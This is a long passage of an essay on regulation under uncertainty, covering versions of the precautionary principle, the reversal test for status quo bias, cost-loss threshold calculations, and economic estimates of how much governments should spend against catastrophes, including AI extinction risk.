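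### The precautionary presumption

Other people want to give the benefit of the doubt to the present state of the world, and they appeal to the precautionary principle. The principle grew out of West German environmental policy in the mid-1970s, and by 2003 some version of it appeared in at least fourteen international documents, according to Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. The versions vary considerably in strength.

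In 1992, governments at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle. They declared that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. A government can follow this principle and still make no rule if it can show that the threat is minor or the measure too expensive.

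In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists went further at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. They wanted precautions against any activity that raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even before science has fully established cause and effect. They also wanted whoever proposes the activity, rather than the public, to bear the burden of proof. The difficulty of meeting this burden depends on what the proponent has to show. A drug company can run a trial to show that a medicine is reasonably safe, but no company can prove that a product will never hurt anyone.

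Sunstein considers the Rio version a truism, but a useful one, because people do sometimes demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly one in five Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps against global warming until it was sure of the problem. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Massachusetts v. EPA* was similar in spirit to the Rio version, as it did not let the agency use remaining uncertainty as an excuse. So even the weak principle would change some decisions.

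Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, keep the heavy burden of proof but apply it to fewer hazards. They demand near-certainty about safety from whoever proposes an action only if the harm could spread through a whole system and end in ruin, an irrecoverable loss such as extinction. For local harms they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They place genetically modified crops among the hazards that could cause such ruin and treat nuclear accidents as comparatively limited.

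Taleb and colleagues argue that small risks of ruin add up when a society takes many of them. If it takes ten thousand independent risks, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin, its chance of surviving them all is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. After fifty thousand such risks, it is below 1%. They also argue that ruin lasts forever, which makes the harm infinite, so any real probability of it outweighs every finite benefit. And because nobody can learn from ruin afterwards, they see no use in demanding evidence of past harm.

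The last point is a strong reply to the case for free experiment. The other two depend on further assumptions. Repeated risks lead to near-certain ruin only if they don't shrink fast enough. If each risk were half as large as the one before, the total chance of ruin would never exceed two in ten thousand. Treating ruin as infinitely costly gives no answer when refusing a technology also carries some chance of ruin, for instance from a pandemic that the technology would have stopped, because both options then have an infinite expected cost.

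Thierer and Taleb can each claim to defend the status quo, because Thierer means the present law and Taleb means the present state of the world. When the law lets people build what they like, the two conflict, as they did in Cambridge, because people can change the world without changing the law. Under US drug law the two have gone together since 1962, when Congress began to require official approval before a new drug goes on sale, so if officials do nothing, the drug stays off the market.

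### Does precaution forbid every option?

Sunstein rejected the strong precautionary principle because it gives no direction. He took it to require regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation creates such risks too. Strict testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market but also keeps useful ones from patients. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. The principle therefore forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

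Arsenic in drinking water was one of Sunstein's main examples. In 2001, American officials were debating whether to tighten the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. The tighter limit would cost more than $200 million a year, and estimates of the lives it would save ran from five a year to more than a hundred. Some researchers think that expensive regulation causes deaths because it makes people poorer, and poorer people die younger. One of them estimated one death for every $7.25 million, which would mean about 28 deaths for $200 million. Sunstein did not vouch for that figure, and other economists dispute it, but under the strong precautionary principle a plausible possibility of harm is enough to count against the tighter limit. The head of the EPA also feared that the expense would force some local water companies to close, leaving their customers to dig wells with even more arsenic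 in them.

Sunstein argued that many people find the precautionary principle helpful, even if it forbids everything, because they overlook some of the risks. They notice what they might lose from the status quo more than what they might gain by changing it, and they tend to think of nature as benign. Someone who compares a nuclear plant with an empty field, without asking where else the electricity will come from, will think the principle clearly rules out the plant.

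One reply is that he attacked an extreme version of the precautionary principle. Most versions apply only to serious harms, and the possible harms of regulating and not regulating are seldom equally grave, so this threshold resolves many of the conflicts. But Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that a threshold cannot resolve all of them, because a precaution's side effects may also be serious enough to meet it.

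Other defenders say that a government's duty not to do harm is stronger than its duty to do good, so it should accept some lost benefits to avoid damage. Steel thinks this backfires, because the distinction between doing and allowing harm, taken at face value, favours inaction. Making a regulation is something a government does, so the stronger duty would count against harm from the regulation, while protecting people from a company's chemicals would fall under the weaker one.

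Steel's own solution relies on proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. He makes this more exact with two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to support a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires preferring the cheaper precautions among those that pass this check.

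Suppose the Cambridge council had adopted one of Steel's versions of the precautionary principle, which says that if there is a scientifically plausible way for an activity to cause a catastrophe, people should phase it out or significantly restrict it. An epidemic from an escaped bacterium was arguably a plausible catastrophe in 1976. The three-month moratorium delayed some research, but nobody could plausibly explain how so short a delay would cause a catastrophe, so the moratorium was consistent with the principle. Once the council knew that containment rules would also restrict the danger, efficiency favoured them over a permanent ban because they had fewer drawbacks. If a country wants to ban nuclear power because of the risk of a meltdown, but would burn coal instead, the same principle counts against the ban if coal could plausibly contribute to a climate catastrophe. The country would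 have to find a precaution that the principle does not also count against, such as stricter reactor standards or a replacement that does not burn fossil fuels.

Steel's method avoids paralysis wherever at least one option carries no comparable danger. It does not determine which version of the precautionary principle to choose, and a council that sets the bar for "plausible" high enough can escape any precaution it dislikes. Sunstein anticipated such amendments and thought they turned the principle into ordinary weighing of risks. That is not quite fair to Steel, whose method can work when nobody has the probabilities that ordinary weighing needs, but the method does bring the principle much closer to such weighing.

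In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson raised a separate objection, proving that a precautionary rule contradicts other conditions he thought any rational chooser should accept. Roughly, the rule tells people to prefer the option less likely to end in catastrophe, provided that the catastrophes are equally bad and the difference in likelihood is large enough. The most disputed condition requires that whenever the odds among ordinary outcomes get slightly worse, some reduction in the likelihood of catastrophe would exactly make up for it. For example, in a gamble with four equally likely results, worth +10, +5, −5 and −10, moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 lowers the average by 0.5, and moving ten points from −10 to −5 restores it.

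Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepted Peterson's proof but denied its condition that enough ordinary gain can make up for a catastrophe, because many supporters of precaution reject it. He also objected that Peterson assumes a full list of possible outcomes. Nobody had such a list when companies began to sell chlorofluorocarbons, which turned out to damage the ozone layer. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, stood by his result.

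Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, has since proved similar results without assuming that people can compare every pair of likelihoods or outcomes. One result concerns a rule that permits either of two options whenever both carry the same chance of catastrophe. If two vaccines carry the same tiny chance of disaster but one more often gives strong immunity, the rule permits either, though anyone sensible would take the better one. Stewart accepts that a defender can avoid this problem by dropping the clause about ties, but he proves a second result for a version of the rule without that clause. Even if Boyer-Kassem is right, his defence does not answer Sunstein, because a council that refuses to trade catastrophes against ordinary gains still has to choose when both of its options could end in catastrophe.

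### Turning the objection on inaction

Suppose a government reversed the strong precautionary principle and refused to make any rule until its supporters proved that it would do no harm. The answer would then always be to make no rule. But the strong principle also gives an answer if it counts only the harm from new technologies and ignores the harm from restricting them. Sunstein's objection works because the principle rests on avoiding possible harm, and both allowing and restricting a technology can cause harm. Someone who defends the present law by saying "first, do no harm" likewise has to explain why the harm a rule might do counts but the harm it might prevent does not.

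The other defences do not have this problem, because they give a reason for favouring one side. If coercion needs special justification, that is a reason to put the burden of proof on the regulator, although the neighbours may say that the law already coerces them. If a law has served well for centuries under similar conditions, its critics should have to explain what it was for. If failures are small and visible, the people who want to prevent an experiment should have to show why. Each defence covers some subjects and not others, so none supports a general presumption for leaving things alone. That phrase is also ambiguous when keeping the law as it is will cause other things to change.

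The strength of a presumption matters as much as its direction. A very weak one only breaks ties, while a stronger one requires a new rule to win by a margin, so it can block rules whose benefits exceed their costs. If the Cambridge council required every rule to save at least twice what it costs, it would reject the invented laboratory rule, which saves $7 million and costs $4 million. The city would then be $3 million worse off on average. Someone who supports the presumption on grounds of liberty may think liberty is worth that loss.

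### The reversal test

Even a person with a good argument for the present law may accept that argument mainly because the law is already in place. Psychologists call an unreasonable preference for the existing option status quo bias, and there is a good deal of evidence for it. In a survey of Californian electricity customers, one group had a reliable supply and another had a much less reliable one at lower rates. About 60% of the first group preferred their own service, and fewer than 6% wanted the other group's. The second group preferred their own service to the first group's in almost the same proportions. Some customers may have chosen their homes or appliances to suit their supply, but it seems unlikely that so many already had exactly the service that suited them.

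In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to detect status quo bias. They ask anyone who thinks it would be bad to move some quantity in one direction whether it would be good to move it in the other. Someone who says both would be bad has to explain why the present value is better than those on either side of it. Few of the possible values can be better than the values on either side, and it would be a coincidence if history had stopped at one of them.

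Someone who opposes cutting the arsenic limit from 50 parts per billion to 10 can be asked whether they would raise it to 90. If they would, they are not attached to the present law. If they would not, they need a reason to think 50 is about right. The limit dated from 1942, when scientists knew much less about arsenic and cancer, so its age is no reason to think it was right.

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test comes from the debate over medical enhancement. Many people think it would be bad for a safe treatment to make everyone more intelligent, and equally bad for everyone to become less so. In their thought experiment, a poison that nobody can remove enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe, permanent gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to cancel the damage, and most people would accept it. Years after people receive the therapy,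 the poison starts to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than before the accident unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would add more poison to the water to stop this. If people would welcome that result, there is a strong case that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

In the example, people first act to preserve one kind of status quo, a level of intelligence. Later they preserve another kind, a course of events, by doing nothing. Someone who merely likes things as they are can approve of both steps without noticing that together they lead to the change they opposed.

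When applied to regulation, the double reversal test leaves out upfront costs. Suppose polluted runoff doubles the arsenic in a town's water, and the town installs filters that bring the level back to 50. Later the runoff stops, and with the filters still running the level falls to 25. If the town would keep the filters on, its residents evidently prefer cleaner water. But the town has already paid for the filters, whereas a town that never had the runoff would have to buy them. Keeping the filters on therefore shows that the benefit exceeds the running costs, but not that it justifies the purchase price. Bostrom and Ord avoid this problem by assuming that the therapy in their example is affordable, but a regulator can't assume that about filters.

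Some defences of the status quo pass the test, most clearly the cost of changing over. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, but switching might cost more than it is worth, which is a good reason to keep American units. The argument from risk can also succeed, but only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains once both are weighted by probability. Uncertainty alone is no reason to favour the present position, because a change may turn out better than expected as well as worse.

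Bostrom and Ord's evolutionary defence closely resembles Burke's. They accept that the ratio of heart size to body size is probably near its best value, because natural selection would have removed a bad one. They doubt that this holds for intelligence, because people's environment and constraints have changed, and evolution selected for reproduction, not happiness. Selection may also never have produced the best design. A defender of an old law can similarly be asked whether the conditions under which it developed still hold, whether it served a purpose that people still share, and whether anybody tried the alternatives.

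The philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a different defence, arguing that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist even when they could replace them with something slightly better. This makes sense for an ancient forest or a medieval town, but hardly for a limit on arsenic. Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they missed one way of answering it.

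The test mostly doesn't apply to the liberty argument, because Bostrom and Ord use it for judgements about consequences, and a person can think that a rule would have good results and still deny that the state may impose it. Supporters of free experiment can pass the test because many of them want fewer rules than there are now, so they are not defending the present amount. Thierer himself complains that governments make rules and forget them, and cites a 2017 Deloitte survey in which 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated. A rule that nobody has revised since its adoption has not gone through the long process of correction that Burke and Hayek relied on. How strict it is now is more likely to reflect what officials knew when they wrote it, and a review might lead them to loosen or tighten it.

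## At what probability is doing nothing the cheaper choice?

A government that sets presumptions aside and wants only the lower expected cost still has to know how likely a harm must be before a rule is worth its cost. Weather forecasters have a formula for this kind of decision. When ice is forecast, a road authority can send out gritting lorries, which costs money even if the road stays dry, or leave them in the depot and risk accidents. *Predictability and economic value* traces the formula, which forecasters call the cost-loss model, to work by Ångström in 1922.

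Doing nothing has the lower expected cost when the probability of the event, p, is below C/L, where C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss if the event occurs without it. As CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value* sets out, an authority that takes the precaution pays C whatever happens, while one that doesn't pays L only if the event occurs, for an expected cost of pL. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which a user should take whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%.

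This version assumes that the precaution works perfectly, which few rules do. Let e be the rule's effectiveness, meaning the share of the expected loss that it prevents, whether by making a disaster less likely or by making it less damaging. Inaction still costs pL. The rule costs C plus the loss it fails to prevent, p(1 − e)L. The rule is therefore cheaper when

pL > C + p(1 − e)L.

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves peL > C, or

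p > C/(eL).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability.

Suppose a government is considering a rule for a new technology. The rule would cost $2 billion, including enforcement, compliance and the benefits people lose because some products arrive late or never. A disaster would cost $100 billion, and the rule would prevent 80% of the expected loss. Doing nothing has the lower expected cost if the probability of a disaster is below 2/(0.8 × 100), or 2.5%.

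| Probability of disaster | Expected cost of inaction | Expected cost of the rule | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.1 billion | $2.02 billion | Inaction |
| 1% | $1 billion | $2.2 billion | Inaction |
| 2.5% | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | Equal |
| 5% | $5 billion | $3 billion | The rule |
| 10% | $10 billion | $4 billion | The rule |

Inaction is the better choice only when p is below 2.5%. Its expected cost rises steadily with p and is zero only if p is zero. At 1%, a government is right to leave the rules alone, but it still accepts an expected loss of $1 billion.

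The threshold depends on how much of the loss the rule would prevent as much as on the hazard. If the rule prevented only 40% of the loss, the threshold would double to 5%. If it prevented less than 2%, the rule would not be worth $2 billion even if the disaster were certain. Knowing that the risk is 5% is therefore not enough to decide whether to regulate.

The example also uses a constant-cost model, in which the rule has a fixed cost and inaction costs nothing unless a disaster occurs, regardless of the date or how strict the rule is. Real costs vary, which changes some of the conclusions.

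### What each mistake can cost

An unnecessary rule wastes at most what it costs. If the technology is perfectly safe, the government has spent $2 billion for nothing, and if there is some danger, the rule's benefits offset part of that cost. The loss from wrongly doing nothing is peL − C, which can be much larger. It is $2 billion when p is 5%, $6 billion when p is 10% and $38 billion when p is 50%.

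This asymmetry is why the threshold is as low as 2.5%, so it isn't a further reason to regulate below that threshold. At a 1% probability, inaction is cheaper by $1.2 billion, and that result already accounts for both the $2 billion cost of regulating and the $100 billion loss the government wants to avoid. If a government faced a hundred separate hazards like this one, each with a 1% chance of disaster, and adopted a rule against every one, it would spend $200 billion to prevent $80 billion of expected losses.

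The asymmetry can also favor doing nothing. A rule that costs $50 billion, perhaps because it bans something useful, has a threshold of 62.5% in this example, so it has the lower expected cost only if the probability of disaster is higher than that.

### When the estimates disagree

Officials rarely have one agreed probability. Suppose one group of scientists puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, another puts it at 10%, and the government thinks each group equally likely to be right.

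The ordinary mean of the two figures is 5.05%, which is above the threshold, so the government should adopt the rule. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1%, so a government that used it would do nothing. The geometric mean seems like a fair middle because 1% is ten times the low estimate and a tenth of the high one.

The geometric mean is the wrong average here. Suppose 2,000 governments face this choice, and the true chance of disaster is 0.1% for half of them and 10% for the other half. About one government in the first group and 100 in the second would have a disaster, a combined rate of 5.05%. They would have expected only 20 disasters using the geometric mean. Doing nothing would cost them about $10.1 trillion in total. Adopting the rule would cost about $6 trillion, with $4 trillion spent on the rules and about $2 trillion lost to the disasters that still happened.

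Using the mean probability works because the costs in the example are linear in p, so doubling the probability doubles the expected loss. Inaction costs $0.1 billion if the optimists are right and $10 billion if the pessimists are. The average is $5.05 billion, which is what the formula gives for a probability of 5.05%. The rule's costs of $2.02 billion and $4 billion average $3.01 billion, which also matches the formula. If the costs were not linear, for instance because the government would choose a stricter rule for a greater danger, the average probability would not be enough to calculate the average cost.

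Some forecasters combine several people's guesses with the geometric mean, or a similar average of odds. That can be sensible if the guesses are rough readings of one quantity and the truth probably lies between them. But a government that believes this should say that its own probability is about 1%. Believing this is different from thinking that one of the two groups is right and not knowing which. A drawback of the geometric mean is that a single guess of zero makes the whole average zero.

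The mean also has a weakness. Nearly all of the 5.05% comes from the higher estimate, so anyone who can get a large number taken seriously can change the answer. Arguing about how much weight the higher estimate deserves is therefore more useful than arguing about which average to use. In this example, the government should adopt the rule if it thinks the pessimists have more than about a 24% chance of being right.

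### What a presumption costs

A presumption against regulation can be added to the formula as a multiplier, k, on C, so that the government regulates only if peL is greater than kC. When k is 1 there is no presumption, and the threshold in the example stays at 2.5%. Setting k to 2 raises it to 5%. Someone who favours precaution could set k below 1, and at 0.5 the threshold falls to 1.25%.

A presumption against regulating costs the most when a hazard falls just below the raised threshold. The rule would have saved nearly kC at a cost of C, so by refusing it the government gives up nearly (k − 1)C. That is $2 billion if k is 2, and $6 billion if k is 4.

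Demands for proof can imply much larger multipliers. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, cites an estimate that the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, means a probability above 99%. A government that waited until it was 99% sure of disaster would have a k of almost 40 and would reject rules that save 39 times what they cost. Even requiring that disaster be more likely than not gives a k of 20. Proof that the technology carries a 10% chance of disaster is a much weaker demand, so people who ask for evidence should say whether they want proof that disaster will happen or proof of the risk.

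One possible reason to set k above 1 is that analysts leave out costs, such as the useful inventions that Hayek thought safety rules prevent. If an agency counted $1 billion of compliance costs and missed $1 billion of lost inventions, a k of 2 would correct the error exactly. But it would be better to add the missing billion to C and set k back to 1, so that the billion isn't counted twice. Analysts leave out benefits too, so this argument needs evidence that estimates for the kind of rule in question usually err in one direction.

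Another reason is that people may stop heeding warnings after false alarms. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the cost-loss model to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who run up a hill for an hour lose about $60 of work, and a wolf would take about $600 of sheep, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of one. He could be wrong as often as nine times in ten, but the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms. In one version of the model, the share of people who obey a warning equals the probability at which forecasters issue it. When protection is cheap, the best threshold in that version is about 58%. If protection costs 1% of the loss, that is equivalent to a k of 58.

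That is a good argument for a high k, but only in some cases. Roulston and Smith found that raising the threshold saves the most when people are moderately intolerant of false alarms. When the events are rare and people are very intolerant, the saving is under 5%, because hardly any forecast is certain enough to persuade them. They also say that the effect of false alarms on compliance is not well understood. The argument also suits a storm warning, which people can ignore, better than a law that inspectors enforce. A regulator that keeps banning harmless products may lose public trust, but its next ban still applies.

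Someone who sets k at 2 for the sake of liberty should be willing to accept up to $2 billion more in expected damage to avoid an unwelcome $2 billion rule. The difficulty of repealing a rule may also be a reason for a high k, though that depends on what the government expects to learn later.

### Working backwards from the cost

An analyst who has no figure for p can still calculate how likely the harm would have to be for the rule to pay for itself. This break-even analysis uses the same formula. The budget office's Circular A-4 suggests it when an agency cannot put a number on an important benefit. The agency reports that the rule pays for itself if the chance of disaster is above 2.5%, and invites people to say whether they think it is, without having to defend a probability of its own.

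The method settles a dispute when every serious estimate falls on the same side of the break-even probability. Some of the scientists put the probability at 0.1% and others at 10%. A rule that costs less than $80 million is worth adopting on either estimate, and one that costs more than $8 billion is not worth adopting on either. Their disagreement matters only for rules that cost between those amounts. For a $2 billion rule, the break-even probability lies between the two estimates, so the government still has to decide how much weight to give each group.

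Shulman and Thornley use a calculation like this for pandemics in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A measure that lowered the annual chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, and they project that the measures they recommend would cost less. Pandemics this bad have happened about once a century, so the measures need to remove only about a fifth of the risk. The unknown here is how well the measures would work, since the probability of a pandemic can be roughly estimated from history.

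The analysis can also work backwards from a past decision to the values behind it. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) does this for American spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that about $3 billion reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 12 in a million. With 340 million Americans, that is about 4,000 lives saved in expectation, or roughly $0.75 million per life. Federal agencies usually value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. Either the country values protection from asteroids less than protection from car crashes, or it has spent too little on asteroid defence, and the calculation cannot show which.

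A break-even figure compares a rule only with doing nothing. A rule that pays for itself at 2.5% may still be a worse use of $2 billion than another rule, and a government with a limited budget has to compare them.

### Regulate, permit or keep watching

So far the government has had to decide using the probability it already has, but Kim Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, adds the possibility that a test could change its decision. He starts from a debate about AI in Europe, where some people invoke the precautionary principle and industry groups have promoted an "innovation principle", under which officials should fully assess how a regulation affects innovation. Kaivanto argues that moderate versions of the two principles are compatible because both require a full account of false alarms (regulating something harmless) and misses (failing to regulate something harmful).

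His model comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. A regulator runs a test on a technology and gets a score. Harmful technologies tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, so any cutoff will produce some false alarms and some misses. The best cutoff is the score at which the evidence is just strong enough. The regulator should intervene when the result is at least R times as likely to come from a harmful technology as from a harmless one, where

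R = (probability of harmless ÷ probability of harmful) × (extra cost of a false alarm ÷ extra cost of a miss).

The $2 billion example fits this if "harmful" means that the disaster will happen unless something prevents it. A false alarm costs $2 billion. A miss costs $78 billion more than regulating would have, because the disaster costs $100 billion and regulating would still have left a cost of $22 billion. When p is 2.5%, R is exactly 1. When p is 1%, R is about 2.5, so the government should regulate only if the test result is at least about 2.5 times as likely from a harmful technology as from a harmless one. When p is 5%, R is about 0.5, so the government should regulate unless the result is more than about twice as likely from a harmless technology.

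If R is small enough, almost no result would persuade the regulator to permit the technology, so waiting for one is pointless. Kaivanto calls this a red light. If R is large enough, almost no result would persuade the regulator to intervene, and the light is green. In between, the evidence could support either choice, and he recommends an amber light, under which the regulator waits and monitors.

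The width of the amber region depends on how well the test separates harmful technologies from harmless ones. Kaivanto measures this as the gap between their average scores divided by the spread of the scores. Suppose the regulator ignores any chance below about 0.3% that a result would change its decision, which corresponds to the figure in his illustrations. When the ratio is 1, the amber region in the $2 billion example runs from a probability of about 0.1% to about 40%. When it is 0.5, the region shrinks to about 0.6% to 10%. When it is zero, the test provides no evidence, so the amber region disappears and Kaivanto's model reduces to the cost-loss rule, with its original threshold of 2.5%.

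He uses this to explain political polarisation. People who don't trust scientists or regulators treat their tests as worthless, so for them there is no amber region. Each group then demands either a ban or complete freedom, depending on its own view of the costs. People with what psychologists call protected values, which they refuse to trade against anything else, reach the same extremes by treating one of the two mistakes as infinitely costly.

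A regulator that gives an amber light must still decide whether the technology can be sold while it watches. Kaivanto proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out a product under supervision, on a limited scale and for a limited time, so that a miss does not do too much harm. There were 142 active sandboxes around the world in 2024, mostly in financial technology. He thinks they suit particular uses of AI but not general-purpose models, because nobody can list all the uses of such a model or, therefore, estimate the cost of a mistake. He also concedes that interest groups would fight over every number in the formula. The model is more useful for identifying disagreements than for settling them.

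### How much to spend against catastrophe

A $2 billion rule is a yes-or-no choice, but governments can usually decide how much to spend. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out the best amount for one extreme hazard, the possibility that AI kills everyone. He starts by comparing it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in the face of a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

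He then values a life at $10 million, based on what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death or accept in extra wages for small increases. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

To get from there to a budget, Jones needs to know what the money would achieve. In his main case, he assumes a single 1% chance of extinction in ten years. No amount of money can remove more than half of that risk. Spending a year's entire GDP would remove half of the removable part, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. He also assumes that people care about their own lives and give no weight to future generations.

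On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best level falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also value a future generation as large as the present population.

Jones also worked out a version of this threshold, the risk below which it is best to spend nothing. By his approximation, the first dollar spent in the main case buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If the risk were 0.1%, it would buy only 30 cents' worth, and the best budget would be zero. With everything else unchanged, the break-even risk is therefore about a third of 1%.

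Because he was unsure of the inputs, Jones drew them at random ten million times, with the risk between 0% and 2% and the effectiveness of spending between zero and very high. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. A government has to choose before it knows the true inputs, so a precaution that would be wasted in a third of cases can still be worth buying, and the 33% is not the probability that governments should do nothing. The $2 billion rule is still the better choice even though there is a 50% chance that the optimistic scientists are right and it is wasteful. For the same reason, the 8.1% average need not be the best budget for a government that doesn't know the inputs.

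Jones's practical claim is more cautious. He told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give an exact figure, only that it was far above present spending. At least 1% of US GDP would be more than $310 billion a year. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing this risk in 2024.

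Economists have questioned almost every input. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, doubts the expert forecasts, which come largely from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, because people handle small probabilities badly and the wording of questions affects the answers. But the median answer in the survey was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, while Jones assumes 1% and finds that spending breaks even at about a third of that. Some spending would still be worthwhile even if the researchers had overstated the risk fifteenfold.

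The result is easier to challenge on effectiveness. Lashkari points out that it was fairly clear what people were buying during the pandemic, and much less clear what spending on AI safety would buy. Some readers go further in comments on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, and one worries that a sudden $100 billion a year could make matters worse. If so, e is negative and no probability of disaster would justify the spending. Jones's range for effectiveness starts at zero, so he never considers this case. Harm seems unlikely from careful spending on a small scale, but it is more plausible with a budget thousands of times larger than the present one.

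Lashkari also observes that most proposals for making AI safer affect how fast companies develop it. If so, they would also delay AI's benefits, a loss that Jones's budget leaves out. Other papers calculate how much risk would be worth accepting for those benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, assumes that AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, but still finds that society should develop it only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. In an earlier paper that assumed growth of 10%, Jones found that people who value extra wealth highly would accept a 33% risk. People who get less out of each extra dollar would accept only 2% or lower, or about 25% if AI also halved death rates from disease. The break-even probability therefore depends mostly on what people want from the technology.

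Chevalier also questions Jones's treatment of extinction as the sum of everyone's individual deaths. The asteroid figures suggest that Americans may not value it that way, although Chevalier thinks the public may simply find small probabilities hard to judge. She also argues that safety research in one country protects everybody, so each government has a reason to let others pay. A country that counts only its own citizens will spend less than the world as a whole should. This makes it unlikely that anyone will pay Jones's total, though it doesn't show that the total is wrong.

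Shulman and Thornley avoid some of these problems by starting with a list of things to buy, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They project that everything on the list would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They estimate a chance of about 1.85% that a catastrophe will kill at least five billion people in the next decade, and assume that buying everything on the list would lower that chance by at least 0.1 percentage points. Like Jones, they don't rely on the value of future generations.

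A catastrophe on that scale would kill at least five in every nine people, so cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount that benefit at 7% a year. This leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. With a cut of 0.5 points, which they think more likely, and less severe assumptions about the value of life and the discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. Since they count only American lives, the United States would gain from paying for the list by itself, whatever other countries did.

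Their weakest number is the 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds that fit the present evidence, and claiming that the list would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. This is a judgement, and they acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures. But on their most cautious figures, the list breaks even if it prevents a catastrophe in about one world in 1,600, so it would still be worth its cost if their estimate were somewhat too high.

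The two papers differ much more on amounts than on principles. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over a decade, while Jones thinks at least $310 billion a year is justifiable. Jones's figure comes from a smooth curve that assumes there is always something more to buy, whereas Shulman and Thornley priced existing proposals. To spend what Jones suggests, a government would need a great many good projects that nobody has yet described. It could spend the first few billion without them, and that money would be well spent on both sets of assumptions.

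## What changes when the costs are not constant?

The 2.5% threshold for the $2 billion rule depends on four simplifying assumptions: the rule comes in only one strength, it costs the same whether the technology proves dangerous or harmless, it costs the same later as now, and the disaster can be only one size. Dropping any of these changes the threshold, sometimes in favour of regulating and sometimes in favour of leaving the rules alone. The new figures are illustrations, not estimates of any real hazard.

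### Rules of different strictness

In 1976, Cambridge had options between banning recombinant DNA research and leaving it unregulated. It could have asked Harvard only to report its experiments, or required secure laboratories for the riskiest ones, which is roughly what it did. Governments can usually start with cheap measures and add expensive ones only if the danger warrants them, so the first steps towards a strict rule tend to cost companies the least.

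Let s be the strictness of a rule, from 0 for no rule to 1 for the full $2 billion version. Suppose a rule of strictness s costs 0.5s + 1.5s² billion dollars and prevents 80ps billion dollars of expected loss, where p is still the probability of disaster. At full strictness, the rule costs $2 billion and prevents 80% of the expected loss, as before.

If p is 2%, the full rule costs $2 billion and prevents $1.6 billion, so a government that compares it only with no rule will do nothing. But as the rule gets stricter, its benefits rise at a rate of 1.6 and its costs at a rate of 0.5 + 3s. The government should tighten the rule until the two rates are equal, at an s of about 0.37. That rule costs about $0.39 billion and prevents about $0.59 billion, a gain of $0.2 billion over doing nothing.

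| Probability of disaster | Gain from the full rule | Best strictness | Gain from the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −$1.6 billion | 0 (no rule) | 0 |
| 1% | −$1.2 billion | 0.1 | $0.015 billion |
| 2% | −$0.4 billion | 0.37 | $0.2 billion |
| 2.5% | 0 | 0.5 | $0.38 billion |
| 5% | $2 billion | 1 | $2 billion |

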